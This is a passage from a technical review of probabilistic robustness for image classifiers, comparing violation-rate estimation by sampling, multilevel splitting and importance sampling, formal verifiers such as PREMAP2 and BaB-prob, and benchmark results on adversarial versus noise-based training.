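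Attacks can estimate the same distribution with less computation, although they can only overestimate the critical radius. Another option is to fix the violation rate and search for the radius by random sampling. *ProCerDCL* (2026), a method for checking whether compilers preserve a network's behaviour, does this for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The median radius was 5.80 at a tolerated failure rate of 0.5%, 6.05 at 1% and 7.40 at 5%. If the boundary were flat, the radius would have to grow by 57% for the failure rate to rise from 0.5% to 5%. It grew by 28%, so failures accumulate faster with distance than this half-space model predicts.

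Checking a smaller tolerance takes more random draws, about 199,000 at 0.5% and 58,000 at 2%. In the ℓ∞ box, the radius at a fixed violation rate had a correlation of 0.50 to 0.86 with the size of the change an attack needed. The radius therefore gives some information about which images are easy to attack, even though the two sizes can differ by a factor of 41 or more.

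## Does a low violation rate protect against an attacker, or only against chance?

The violation rate V estimates risk only for inputs that arrive roughly like uniform random draws. Attackers choose their inputs, and real sensor noise is seldom uniform. How much protection a low V indicates depends on whether a system faces uniform random inputs, sensor noise or an attacker, and on how many inputs it handles.

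### Who picks the input

Attackers with a copy of the network can compute its gradient, so the effort they need barely depends on V. In the half-space example with equal weights, V is about 10^−547 for a CIFAR-10 image, but a single gradient is enough to find a violating input.

Hiding the weights doesn't help much if the attacker can submit inputs and read the scores. In the same example, the attacker submits the original image, then changes one colour value at a time. Each shift in the margin reveals one weight, so the attacker needs d + 1 submissions, or 3,073 for CIFAR-10 and 150,529 for a 224 by 224 colour image. The gradient of a real network varies from place to place, so the attacker would have to repeat the procedure, but the number of submissions grows with d and does not depend on 1/V.

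V does set the cost for an attacker who submits random inputs and makes no use of the answers except to see whether one has worked. The chance of at least one success in n independent tries is

1 − (1 − V)^n

The first success comes after 1/V tries on average, and 3/V tries give a 95% chance of one.

| V | Average number of random tries | Time at 1,000 tries a second |
|---|---|---|
| 10^−3 | 1,000 | 1 second |
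| 10^−6 | 1 million | 17 minutes |
| 10^−9 | 1 billion | 12 days |
| 10^−12 | 1 trillion | 32 years |

Few real attackers are so restricted, since someone who can submit a billion images can usually use the earlier answers to choose later images. The table better describes chance failures. Sensor noise, rounding and compression change inputs but aren't designed to cause errors, and every input the system processes counts as one try.

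### Safety engineering and security

Engineers rarely demand that a component never fail. Webb and colleagues argue for measuring V on these grounds, writing that "most practical applications have some acceptable level of risk". Their example is a network that classifies objects in the path of a self-driving car. Nobody is likely to train a perfectly robust one, and if somebody did, it would probably be too large for a formal proof of its robustness, but the manufacturer still has to decide whether to put the car on the road.

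Zhao connects the argument to safety standards. Engineers measure the reliability of a system that runs continuously, such as flight control software, by its failures per unit of time. For a system that responds to occasional signals, such as the emergency shutdown of a nuclear plant, they use the probability of failure per demand. Standards such as IEC 61508 set tolerated values for these figures according to how much harm a failure could do. A violation rate can be used to calculate such figures. Zhao therefore links probabilistic robustness to safety and worst-case robustness to security.

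The security objection is that an attacker searches for failures directly, however rare they are. Webb and colleagues accept this. They write that the distance to the closest counterexample may matter more than how common counterexamples are when there is an effective adversary, and that their method can miss counterexamples if their total probability is below its cut-off. In one of their experiments on MNIST digits, the cut-off was e^−250, or about 10^−109. A half-space classifier for MNIST with equal weights has a V of about 10^−141 at twice the attack radius. With that cut-off, the method would return a rate of zero for an image on which a gradient attack always succeeds.

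Both sides are right about the case they have in mind, random noise or a deliberate attacker, and they mostly disagree about which one a given system faces. A car's camera faces noise constantly and may never meet an attacker, while a spam filter or a face-recognition lock meets people who want it to fail.

### One failure in a billion frames

Even when chance is the only threat, a small V can produce many violations if the network processes enough inputs. Suppose V is 10^−9 per camera frame, the camera takes 30 frames a second, and a million cars each drive for an hour a day. Each car processes 108,000 frames a day, so it averages one violation about every 25 years. The fleet processes 1.08 × 10^11 frames and averages about 108 violations a day.

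The rate is about 10^−4 per hour of driving. For systems in continuous operation, the least demanding level of IEC 61508 allows fewer than 10^−5 dangerous failures an hour, and the most demanding allows fewer than 10^−8. If every violation were dangerous and nothing else in the car caught it, V would have to be below about 9 × 10^−11 to meet the least demanding level and 9 × 10^−14 to meet the most demanding. Most misread frames are surely harmless. Zhao stresses that safety is a property of the whole system, including its backups and human oversight, and that we cannot judge it from the network alone.

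The figure of 108 doesn't require the frames to be independent, because expected numbers add up whether or not the events are related. Independence does affect how the violations are spread. Suppose the car acts on a mistake only if it lasts for ten frames in a row. If frames are independent, ten given frames in a row all fail with probability 10^−90, which in practice never happens. If instead each mistake lasts a full second, the 108 misread frames form between three and four episodes a day, each long enough for the car to act on.

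Real frames are somewhere between these extremes. Electronic noise is mostly new in each frame, while dirt on the lens and a low sun persist. The scene persists too, and V depends on the scene. An average V of 10^−9 could mean that every frame has that rate, or that one frame in 100 million shows a scene with a V of 10% and all other frames are safe. In that scene the network would fail about three times a second for as long as the car was there.

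An average over the wrong mix of scenes therefore misleads. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) divides the input space into small cells, estimates the network's robustness in each, and weights the cells by the operational profile, which is how often each kind of input occurs in use. The result is a probability of misclassification per input. Suppose 99% of frames come from open road, where V is 10^−9, and 1% from tunnel exits, where it is 10^−4. The weighted rate is then about 10^−6, and the fleet has about 108,000 violations a day instead of 108.

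*Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) argues that testers waste effort on adversarial examples that a system will hardly ever meet. It proposes searching for "operational" ones, which are relatively likely to occur in use.

### Noise that neighbouring pixels share

Uniform sampling changes each pixel independently, whereas glare, blur and wrong exposure change many pixels together. In high dimensions, even a slight correlation between pixel changes can turn a low violation rate into a high one.

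Take the equal-weight classifier for CIFAR-10 in a box with 16 times the attack radius. The boundary is six standard deviations away, so V is 10^−9. Now let the noise on each colour value keep its size but give every pair of values a correlation ρ. The standard deviation of the sum grows by a factor of

√(1 + (d − 1)ρ)

With d = 3,072 and ρ = 1%, the factor is 5.6, so the boundary is now only 1.07 standard deviations away. If the noise is normal, the failure rate rises from one in a billion to 14%, even though a 1% correlation between pixels would be hard to see in a picture.

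The error can also go the other way. If half the weights are positive and half negative, all of the same size, the shared part of the noise cancels out and the failure rate drops slightly below 10^−9. The direction of the error in a real network depends on whether its margin responds to changes that pixels share. So the argument from acceptable risk requires V to be measured under noise like the system's own. Zhao likewise says that the perturbations and their radius should come from the system's specification and operational profile.

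### What PRBench measured

In the experiments of Robey and colleagues, trained networks that resisted noise did not necessarily resist attack. PRBench, a benchmark that Zhang and colleagues published in November 2025, tests this on a larger scale. It covers 229 trained models, 7 image datasets and 10 architectures, from a small convolutional network with 1.1 million parameters to a transformer with 307 million.

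The benchmark compares ordinary training with adversarial training, which fits the network to the worst changes an attack finds, and risk-based training, which uses random changes. The simplest risk-based method adds one uniform random change to each training image, and the method of Robey and colleagues draws 20. A hybrid, AT-PR, runs PGD from several starting points and trains on the adversarial example deepest inside a violating region. Zhao's guide had proposed this idea as looking for the widest peak of the loss rather than the tallest.

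The results are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The noise is uniform in an ℓ∞ ball, and a radius of 0.03 stands for 8/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Mean V at 0.03 | Mean V at 0.12 | Images with V of at most 1% at 0.03 | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.85% | 2.36% | 52.93% | 89.82% | 0% |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 0.88% | 29.52% | 94.90% | 0% |
| PGD adversarial training | 83.83% | 0.37% | 5.15% | 98.01% | 46.34% |
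| AT-PR | 86.35% | 0.32% | 4.54% | 98.24% | 44.01% |

Training on uniform noise cuts the mean violation rate by more than half but gives no protection against AutoAttack. Adversarial training cuts the rate further and also stops many attacks. However, AutoAttack still changes the answer on 45% of the images that the PGD-trained network gets right, while a random change does so 0.37% of the time.

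The method of Robey and colleagues kept 41.79% accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack but 0% under the attack of Carlini and Wagner. PGD most likely got stuck on this network, so testing with PGD alone would have made the network look more robust than it is.

### What the mean hides

PRBench reports the mean of V over the test images and, following Robey and colleagues, the share of images whose V is at most a tolerated level, such as 1%.

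Here too, a small group of images accounts for most of the mean. With standard training, the mean V is 2.36%, but 89.82% of images have a V of at most 1%. Those images add at most 0.90 percentage points to the mean, so the remaining tenth must have an average V of at least 14%.

Both numbers come from only 100 random draws per image, so an image with a true V of 3% passes the 1% test about one time in five. The mean is more precise because it pools more than 800,000 draws, but even that is too few to detect a rate of 10^−9.

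The choice of images matters more. PRBench reasonably counts only images that the network classifies correctly without noise, since keeping a wrong answer under noise is not robustness. Zhang and colleagues note that the code of Robey and colleagues also includes misclassified images. Multiplying the share at 1% by the clean accuracy gives the share of all test images that a network classifies correctly without noise and keeps classifying correctly under it. This share is 89.4% for uniform-noise training, 85.2% for standard training, 83.2% for the method of Robey and colleagues and 82.2% for PGD adversarial training. PGD training is therefore the worst of the four when all images are counted, although it was the best among correctly classified images.

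### Is separate training for noise unnecessary?

Zhang and colleagues draw what they call a "bold hypothesis" from these results, that there may be little practical need for methods that target V directly, since strong adversarial training already lowers V so much. They say resistance to noise comes "for free" with adversarial training, but the reverse does not hold.

The half-space model explains why we should expect this. If an image's nearest violation lies outside the box, V is zero, and V is still far too small to measure in a somewhat larger box. Training that moves the nearest violation outwards must therefore lower V. Training on random changes gets no signal from violations that those changes never reach.

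Still, "for free" ignores the loss of clean accuracy, which is 11 percentage points for the PGD-trained network. A system that faces only chance needs the right answer on a noisy image, whether or not the clean one was easy. Multiplying clean accuracy by one minus the mean V gives the probability that the network gets an image right and still does after a uniform random change:

| Training | Radius 0.03 | Radius 0.08 | Radius 0.12 |
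|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.6% | 72.3% | 44.6% |
| Uniform noise | 93.3% | 85.6% | 66.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 92.8% | 89.8% | 79.6% |
| PGD adversarial training | 83.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% |

The network trained on Gaussian noise is about nine points better than the PGD-trained one at the smallest radius and level with it at the largest. For ViT-Large, a pre-trained transformer with 307 million parameters, even ordinary training does better than PGD training at radius 0.12 (86.7% against 85.6%). So the hypothesis looks right for someone who wants protection from both noise and attacks, but on this evidence adversarial training is a poor choice for someone who is sure that nobody will attack.

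Zhang and colleagues caution that the hypothesis is an observation under one evaluation setting, which they hope will prompt others to confirm or refute it, and they deny that methods aimed at V are obsolete. Adversarial training is also slower. On the ResNet-18, an epoch (one pass through the training data) took 30 seconds with PGD and 160 seconds with AT-PR, compared with 3 seconds for standard or uniform-noise training.

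Their other reservation is that adversarially trained networks generalise less well. The gap in probabilistic robustness between training and test images is 11.4 points with PGD training and 4.8 points with uniform-noise training. This gap must include misclassified images, because the PGD-trained network scores 99.63% on the test images it classifies correctly, so the gap on correctly classified images can be at most 0.37 points. Much of the 11.4-point gap is therefore probably the usual loss of clean accuracy on new images, counted a second time.

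Newer work has blurred the line between the two kinds of training. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, start from a lower bound on probabilistic robustness, written in terms of how far apart two probability distributions are. Once the terms cancel, the bound is a short argument about the loss. The usual loss for a classifier is minus the logarithm of the probability that it gives the right class. When the classifier is wrong, that probability is at most one half, so the loss is at least ln 2, or 0.69. A share V of the random changes has a loss of at least 0.69, so the average loss under noise is at least 0.69V, and therefore

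V ≤ (average loss under noise) / 0.69

The theorem divides by the smallest loss at any violating input, which is never below 0.69. Minimising the bound means minimising the average loss under random noise, which training on noise already does. The method differs in how it estimates that average. It samples adversarial examples and gives each a weight that shrinks exponentially as its loss grows. The paper reports that this consistently improves resistance to noise, and that the same weights can also improve it in ordinary PGD training.

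### Sampled rates and attack distances

One study appears to contradict the claim that V does not reliably indicate resistance to attack. In *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020) present a tool called PROVERO and report that a radius found by random sampling correlates strongly with the distance attacks need to succeed.

PROVERO decides whether V is at most a threshold θ, without estimating V itself. It allows an error margin η and a small chance δ of a wrong answer. If V is at most θ, it answers yes with probability at least 1 − δ, and if V is above θ + η, it answers no with at least that probability. If V is between θ and θ + η, either answer is acceptable.

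PROVERO needs far fewer samples than estimation when V is far from the threshold θ. Take θ = 10%, η = 0.1% and δ = 1%. Estimating V precisely enough to decide would take more than 55 million samples. PROVERO first tests easier claims, such as whether V is below 3% or above 25%, and moves the tests closer to the threshold only if these are inconclusive. If the true V is 30%, it needs 4,246 samples.

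Baluta and colleagues ask why anyone worried about attackers should care about V, since an attacker would exploit the weakest point. One of their answers is randomized smoothing, which classifies by majority vote over noisy copies of an input. Network A may have its nearest violation farther away than network B and still misclassify more than half of the noisy copies. Smoothing A then gives the wrong answer, so B is the better choice if it classifies most of the copies correctly. V is therefore useful against attackers, as long as it is measured with the same noise used for smoothing.

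They also give an empirical answer. For each image, they found the largest radius at which PROVERO still certifies a V below 10^−3, and called it the adversarial hardness. They compared it with the smallest radius at which an attack succeeded, on 33 MNIST networks and 5 large ImageNet networks, using 25 images per network. The average correlation was 0.858 for PGD in the ℓ∞ norm and 0.844 for Carlini and Wagner's attack in the ℓ2 norm.

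The agreement is weaker for large images. The five ImageNet networks average 0.72 and 0.65, with Inception-v3 lowest at 0.58 and 0.49. The paper reports significance below the 1% level for every network, but with 25 images the smallest correlation in its table, 0.39, would not reach that level.

The two radii can be highly correlated and still differ by a large factor, because multiplying one of them by a constant leaves the correlation unchanged. In the half-space model with equal weights, V reaches 10^−3 at 16 times the attack radius for MNIST and 217 times for a 224 by 224 colour image. If the factor were 217 for every image, the correlation would be exactly 1, but the certified radius would still overstate the safe distance under attack by a factor of 217. Baluta and colleagues warn that hardness is not the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

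PROVERO's certificates for ImageNet networks can guarantee little against an attacker. The largest ball in the ImageNet part of the study has an ℓ2 radius of 14/255. For a 224 by 224 image and a flat decision boundary, a violation rate V below 2 × 10^−3 in that ball guarantees only that the boundary is more than about 0.0004 from the image.

PRBench also measures attacks differently, by accuracy under AutoAttack at a fixed radius. At 8 grey levels, this accuracy is 0% whether attacks need one grey level or seven, so it doesn't show small improvements. Suppose the boundary is flat and V is 1% at 8 grey levels on CIFAR-10, which makes the attack radius 0.2 grey levels. Training that doubles the attack radius to 0.4 lowers V to about 2 in a million. PROVERO would record a large gain, but AutoAttack at 8 grey levels would still succeed on every image. Training on noise may well have made attacks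 slightly harder in this way without changing the benchmark's score.

The last difference is in what the two studies compare. PROVERO's correlations are between images within one network, and images that lie close to the boundary are fragile by any measure. Baluta and colleagues go further and suggest using hardness to compare two networks, which doesn't follow, because training can change the factor between the two radii. PRBench offers a check on this at a fixed radius. Besides PGD and AT-PR, it includes five variants of adversarial training that change the loss or the way of finding adversarial examples. Dividing accuracy under AutoAttack by clean accuracy puts both measures on the same footing, as a share of the images that each network gets right:

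| Training (CIFAR-10, ResNet-18) | Mean V at 0.03 | Correctly classified images that survive AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| AT-PR | 0.32% | 51.0% |
| KL-PGD | 0.37% | 51.1% |
| PGD | 0.37% | 55.3% |
| MART | 0.44% | 57.1% |
| TRADES | 0.45% | 58.8% |
| CLP | 0.47% | 60.2% |
| ALP | 0.73% | 65.4% |

Apart from one tie, the lower a network's violation rate, the more images the attack breaks. Several of the differences in V are small enough to be sampling error, and the pattern is less regular on the transformers, but on three of them KL-PGD again has both the lowest V and the fewest images that survive the attack. This may be because the methods that resist attacks best leave more images barely classified correctly, so random noise causes some of them to be misclassified. Choosing the network with the lowest V among these seven would have meant choosing the one easiest to attack.

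## Can the violation rate of an image-scale network be computed or bounded?

Exact counting is infeasible for image-scale networks, so nearly every study estimates V by drawing random inputs and counting the failures. This works very well for rates above about one in a million. For lower rates, researchers have tried more sophisticated sampling methods and proofs.

### How many samples does it take?

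Suppose that less than a share R of the region is acceptable. Then the chance that n independent uniform draws all turn out acceptable is below R^n. If all of them do, and n is large enough that R^n is at most δ, we can rule out such a low share with confidence 1 − δ. Solving for n gives

n ≥ ln δ / ln R

In their 2025 paper on preimage bounds, Marzari and colleagues take this from a slightly more general 1942 result by the statistician Samuel Wilks. Under Wilks's result, with the same confidence, at least a share R of the region has a margin no lower than the lowest among the n draws.

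The number of random draws needed to bound the violation rate doesn't depend on the input dimension d. If none of 1,379 draws fails, we can exclude violation rates above 0.5% with 99.9% confidence, whether the network steers an aircraft with 5 inputs or classifies a photograph with 150,528. If some draws fail, the standard error of the estimated rate, √(V(1 − V)/n) for a true rate V and n draws, doesn't depend on d either.

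Cutting the chance of a wrong conclusion from one in a thousand to one in a billion only triples the number of draws, to 4,135. Small violation rates require many more draws, because n grows in proportion to 1/V.

| Rate to rule out (99.9% confidence) | Draws needed, none failing | Time, small network | Time, DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1,379 | under a second | 1 second |
| 10^−6 | 6.9 million | 2 seconds | 83 minutes |
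| 10^−9 | 6.9 billion | 28 minutes | 58 days |
| 10^−12 | 6.9 trillion | 19 days | 158 years |
| 10^−167 | 7 × 10^167 | never | never |

The times are based on speeds that Webb and colleagues reported in 2018. They made 5 billion draws in about twenty minutes on a small fully connected network, and 5 million in about an hour on a DenseNet, an image classifier with about 2 million parameters. Newer hardware is much faster, but it moves the limit by only a few rows.

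### What is left for a proof?

If the violation rate V is 3%, 10,000 random draws will include about 300 violations, enough to estimate V to within a third of a percentage point. A proof would replace very high confidence with certainty, and that gain is rarely worth much.

If V is 10^−167, the random draws find no violations, just as they would if none existed. Whether any exist matters to anyone worried about an attacker, but a gradient attack or a yes-or-no verifier can already distinguish the two cases without computing a volume.

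Rates in between are too small to measure by sampling but large enough for violations to occur by chance in use. The fleet of a million cars needed a V of about 9 × 10^−14 per frame to meet the most demanding level of IEC 61508. Confirming that by plain sampling would take 7.7 × 10^13 draws, or about seven months on the small network and 1,750 years on the DenseNet. PROVERO, the threshold test of Baluta and colleagues, uses fewer draws when V is far above the threshold but doesn't remove this limit.

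### Multilevel splitting

Webb and colleagues estimated the rate of rare violations with adaptive multilevel splitting. The method builds on an idea that Kahn and Harris published in 1951 for estimating how many particles pass through a barrier. It replaces one rare event with a chain of common ones. Hardly any random inputs are violations, but a tenth of them are, by definition, in the tenth with the lowest margins, and a tenth of those are in the lowest hundredth.

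1. Draw N inputs uniformly from the region and compute their margins.
2. Find the level that a tenth of the inputs lie below.
3. Discard the other inputs and copy the survivors at random until there are N again.
4. Move each copy by M small random steps, refusing any step that leaves the region or rises above the level. This spreads the copies over the remaining low ground.
5. Go back to step 2, until the level reaches zero. Then count the share of inputs that violate the property.

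Each full round contributes a factor of 0.1. If there are three full rounds and 40% of the final inputs are violations, the estimate of V is 0.1³ × 0.4, or 4 × 10^−4.

With N = 10,000 and M = 1,000, each round takes about 10 million runs of the network, so a rate of 10^−9 takes about 90 million runs and a rate of 10^−167 about 1.7 billion. Because the number of runs grows with log(1/V) instead of 1/V, the method can estimate rates too small for plain sampling.

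The guarantee is much weaker, though. The estimate is unbiased if the margin varies continuously and every round starts from exact random samples of the remaining region, which short random walks only approximate. If a run ends on a violating input, that input is a counterexample, so V is positive. If the run stops at the cut-off and returns zero, this is evidence that V is zero or very small, but not proof. A small pocket of violations surrounded by inputs with large margins is easy to miss, because the early rounds discard its surroundings and the copied samples gather elsewhere.

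The first test used 500 collision-detection properties of a network with six inputs. A formal verifier had already shown that 172 of them had violations. Splitting found a counterexample for all 172, typically in about three seconds. Plain sampling with 10 billion draws took about three minutes per property and missed the eight with the rarest violations.

For images, Webb and colleagues used a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 256 units on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the DenseNet on CIFAR-100. On all three datasets the estimates agreed with plain sampling wherever plain sampling found enough violations to compare, and they took minutes instead of twenty minutes or an hour. CIFAR-10 needed longer random walks than MNIST for similar accuracy. At smaller radii they had nothing to compare with, so the agreement covers only the rates for which splitting was least needed. (The estimates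 did settle down as the walks got longer, which is some reassurance.)

They also tracked V on MNIST while training a convolutional network with a method that proves robustness at a radius of 0.1. V at radius 0.2 fell during training, but V at 0.3 started to rise again after about 20 epochs. The proof method ran out of memory at both 0.2 and 0.3. On images, such an estimate is probably most useful for tracking how one network changes during training, since it takes little computation.

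### Following the gradient

Random steps in thousands of dimensions seldom move toward a violation, so Webb and colleagues suggested gradient-based moves. In *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021) kept the splitting but turned it into a hypothesis test, which declares a network locally robust if the estimated failure probability is below a critical level. Their guarantees hold for a finite number of samples, and they ran the test on large networks. *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (2023) then added the gradients, which backpropagation provides with little computation.

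*Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling*, by Tit and Furon, uses an adversarial attack to guide importance sampling. Importance sampling draws from a substitute distribution that produces failures often, and corrects for this by weighting each failure by the ratio of its probability density under the real noise to its density under the substitute. Suppose the noise is Gaussian and a flat boundary is six standard deviations away, so that one draw in a billion fails. If the sampler centres its draws on the nearest boundary point, half of them fail, and 1,000 draws give the failure probability to within about 8%, in any dimension.

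Tit and Furon tested their method on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They acknowledge that it depends on how good the attack is and that it cannot handle very high-dimensional data such as ImageNet. An attack that misses a second violating region makes the estimate too low.

To estimate a tiny V, this method must first find a nearby violation, which already settles the security question. Under the half-space model, the volume is then Φ(−a/σ), where a is the distance to the violation, and no sampling is needed. The first-order reliability method, one of the classical engineering methods in Tit and Furon's comparison, does this calculation. Importance sampling adds a correction for curvature, which matters for the failure probability under noise but not for whether an attacker can succeed.

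### Proving that part of the region is safe

To get a sound upper bound on V, a verifier has to find a set of inputs that it can prove acceptable. V is then at most the fraction of the region outside that set.

The standard tool is linear relaxation. The hidden units of most verified networks output max(z, 0), where z is a weighted sum of the previous layer. If the verifier knows that z stays positive throughout the region, the unit is simply z, and if z stays negative, the unit is 0. Otherwise the unit is unstable, and the verifier traps it between two straight lines. If z ranges from −1 to 3, for instance, the output is at most 0.75(z + 1) and at least αz, for any α between 0 and 1 that the verifier likes. Carrying these lines through all the layers gives a linear function that is below the margin everywhere in the region:

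m(x) ≥ b + a₁x₁ + … + a_d x_d

Every input that makes the right-hand side positive is proved acceptable. These inputs form a polytope (a shape with flat faces), which is the region with one slice cut off.

Each unstable unit loosens the bound. The verifier can remove this looseness by splitting the inputs into those with z below 0 and those with z at or above 0, because the unit is exactly linear in each piece. This can work better than cutting the input space into boxes. For the network with the violating triangle, halving boxes never finishes along the triangle's sloping edge. But that network has only two hidden units, and after a split on each, the output is linear in every piece and the polytopes fit the triangle exactly.

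With 3,072 inputs, the advantage of splitting on units is much larger, because halving every input coordinate just once would produce 2^3072 boxes. Splitting on units can also produce exponentially many pieces, since the number can double with every unstable unit, but a verifier can often stop after splitting on a few important ones.

A linear bound also makes it possible to certify very small rates without any sampling. If the bound is b at the original image, Hoeffding's inequality gives

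V ≤ exp(−b² / (2ε²‖a‖₂²))

for the ℓ∞ box of radius ε, and the network is now an arbitrary one instead of a half-space classifier. PROVEN, a 2019 tool, bounds probabilities from linear functions in this general way. So the choice between sampling and ordinary verification isn't quite as stark as it looked, provided that the linear bound is tight enough.

### PREMAP and its successor on image patches

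PREMAP, the 2024 tool for preimages, combines linear relaxation with splitting but was limited to fully connected networks of moderate size. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) extends it to convolutional networks in a version called PREMAP2. PREMAP2 keeps a list of pieces and works on the one where the proved polytope falls furthest short of the acceptable volume. It chooses a unit to split on, mainly by how much error the relaxation of that unit causes, and adjusts the lines (the α above) so that the polytope contains as many acceptable samples as possible. It can stop at any time, and whatever it has proved by then remains valid.

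They tested it on images of 32 by 32 pixels, with a patch of between 3 × 3 and 6 × 6 pixels that could take any colours while the rest of the image stayed fixed. A run was complete when the polytopes covered 90% of the acceptable volume, and the limit was ten minutes. These are the results for traffic signs:

| Tool | Network | Average share of acceptable volume proved | Runs that reached 90% | Average time |
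|---|---|---|---|---|
| PREMAP | fully connected | 54% | 50% | 310 s |
| PREMAP2 | fully connected | 88% | 85% | 109 s |
| ProbSpec (splits inputs) | fully connected | 31% | 29% | 396 s |
| PREMAP | convolutional | 37% | 36% | 392 s |
| PREMAP2 | convolutional | 71% | 70% | 204 s |
| ProbSpec (splits inputs) | convolutional | 12% | 13% | 488 s |

This is an advance in scale, and it confirms that splitting on inputs doesn't work here. But only the patch varies, so the region has between 27 and 108 dimensions rather than 3,072. The convolutional network is also small, with four layers, although the first layer has 28,800 units.

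Björklund and colleagues note that most non-adversarial changes leave the class unchanged, so the acceptable set usually fills close to 100% of the region. With its default settings, PREMAP2 draws 10,000 random samples before it proves anything. If none fails, V is below 0.07% with 99.9% confidence. The proof that follows may take minutes, and PREMAP2 can complete it by showing only that V is at most about 10%. That bound is certain, but much looser than the one from sampling.

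Even the 10% is partly statistical, because PREMAP2 proves that every input in the polytopes is acceptable but estimates the polytopes' volume by sampling. Björklund and colleagues added confidence intervals for these estimates, and at 2,000 samples most of these intervals were less than a percentage point wide.

The certificates also offer little protection against the threat that motivates them, which is someone sticking a patch on a road sign. If a proof covers 90% of all patterns, the attacker can still choose from the other 10%.

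The volumes seem informative about the images themselves. Björklund and colleagues combined one traffic sign and three unrelated photographs into each picture and moved a 4 × 4 patch across it. Wherever random patches could change the answer, the patch was on the quadrant with the sign. In about a fifth of the pictures, they found no patch that could change it. They estimated these volumes from random samples, not from the polytopes, so the result supports measuring V over a small patch but hardly supports proving it.

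### Why boxes fail in high dimension

Polytopes are hard to measure, and many tools prefer boxes, whose volume is a simple product. In the half-space example with equal weights this choice is fatal. Rescale each coordinate so that 0 is the attacker's choice and 1 the opposite limit, which makes an input acceptable if its coordinates add up to more than d/4. A box without violations needs lower limits that add up to at least d/4, and its volume is largest when each of them is 1/4. It then fills

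(3/4)^d

of the region. That is 24% with five inputs and about 10^−384 with 3,072, although all but 10^−547 of the region is acceptable. A single flat cut describes the same set perfectly.

Li and colleagues' probabilistic hulls, which appeared in April 2026, bound the probability of safe behaviour under Gaussian noise using boxes of inputs. The method samples points near the safety boundary, fits a regression tree that cuts the input space along it, and uses a linear-relaxation verifier to try to prove each leaf entirely safe or entirely unsafe. The probability of a box is a product of one-dimensional Gaussian probabilities, so the final range has no sampling error. For nine ACAS Xu networks with 5 inputs, the guaranteed range was between 1.5 and 7.6 percentage points wide and took at most six and a half minutes to compute. For a rocket-landing controller with 9 inputs, it was between 8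 and 65 points wide. Li and colleagues call this benchmark high-dimensional and say the method still suffers from the curse of dimensionality in the worst case.

RF-ProVe, which Marzari and colleagues published in November 2025, also returns boxes, but it sacrifices soundness for speed. It labels 20,000 random inputs by running the network, trains a forest of shallow decision trees on them, and takes the leaves that contain only acceptable inputs as candidates. A leaf with few samples may contain only acceptable ones by chance, so the tool draws up to 1,379 new samples in each candidate and keeps the box only if all of them are acceptable. By Wilks' lemma, at most 0.5% of such a box violates the property, with 99.9% confidence. That confidence applies to each box separately, and a forest can propose thousands of candidates, so the tool may keep a few boxes that exceed the 0.5% limit. In the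 experiments, the final sets contained at most 0.3% violating volume.

On an aircraft-formation task called Dubins rejoin, RF-ProVe covered 90% of the acceptable inputs with 136 boxes in 66 seconds. PREMAP, which is sound, covered 79% with 1,002 polytopes in 656 seconds. Giving up soundness for these gains is worthwhile when a controller's engineers want a short list of safe operating conditions.

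The method would not transfer to images. Its coverage theorem needs more than n/ξ^d training samples, where n is the 1,379 from Wilks' lemma, d is the number of inputs, and ξ is the side of the smallest box the method must resolve, as a fraction of the region's side. Since ξ can be at most a third, this means at least 335,000 samples for 5 inputs and about 10^1469 for CIFAR-10. The purity test works in any dimension, but in the half-space example it would accept the entire CIFAR-10 box after 1,379 clean draws, which is no different from plain sampling. Marzari and colleagues left images out, calling such datasets "less meaningful for safety analysis" because their inputs lack the clear meaning of a speed or an angle.

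### BaB-prob: 3,072 inputs under very small noise

*BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) handles the largest regions among these verifiers and extends splitting on units to probabilistic verification. It checks whether a network is right with probability at least 95% when Gaussian noise is added to the input. For each piece produced by the splitting, it computes lower and upper bounds on the probability that the noisy input lies in that piece and the network answers correctly. It sums these bounds over all pieces and keeps splitting the piece with the widest gap until the total lower bound reaches 95% or the total upper bound falls below 95%. Wang and Tsiotras prove that this procedure always ends with the correct answer for networks built from max(z, 0) units.

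Each run had a 120-second time limit. The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 problems that each method decided. The last column shows the better of the two BaB-prob variants.

| CIFAR-10 network | PROVEN (no splitting) | Splitting on inputs | BaB-prob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 10 layers of 1,024 units | 50% | 43% | 100% |
| Convolutional, 2 layers of 16 channels | 87% | 27% | 100% |
| Convolutional, 4 layers of 16 channels | 17% | 0% | 70% |
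| Convolutional, 4 layers of 32 channels | 3% | 0% | 33% |

All 3,072 inputs vary here, whereas PREMAP2's patches vary only some of them. However, the noise has a length below 0.01 in 99.7% of draws. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, each colour value then moves by a standard deviation of only about 0.04 grey levels, so saving the noisy picture as an ordinary image file would round the noise away. And if the boundary is flat, a failure rate below 5% means only that the boundary is more than 0.0003 from the image. Attacks on ordinary CIFAR-10 networks typically have to move the image hundreds of times farther than that.

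The certificates are also statistical. Computing the Gaussian probabilities exactly is slow in high dimension, so Wang and Tsiotras estimate each one from 100,000 draws, and over 99.5% of their certificates reach a confidence above 99.99%. Plain sampling can show with 99.99% confidence that V is below 5% if none of 180 draws is a violation. Wang and Tsiotras used a sampling tool's answers as the ground truth when they checked their verifier on toy networks.

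The algorithm is still sound in principle and might one day work with exact probabilities and much stricter thresholds. At a threshold of 95%, however, a few hundred random draws give the same information faster.

### Is the proof effort worth it?

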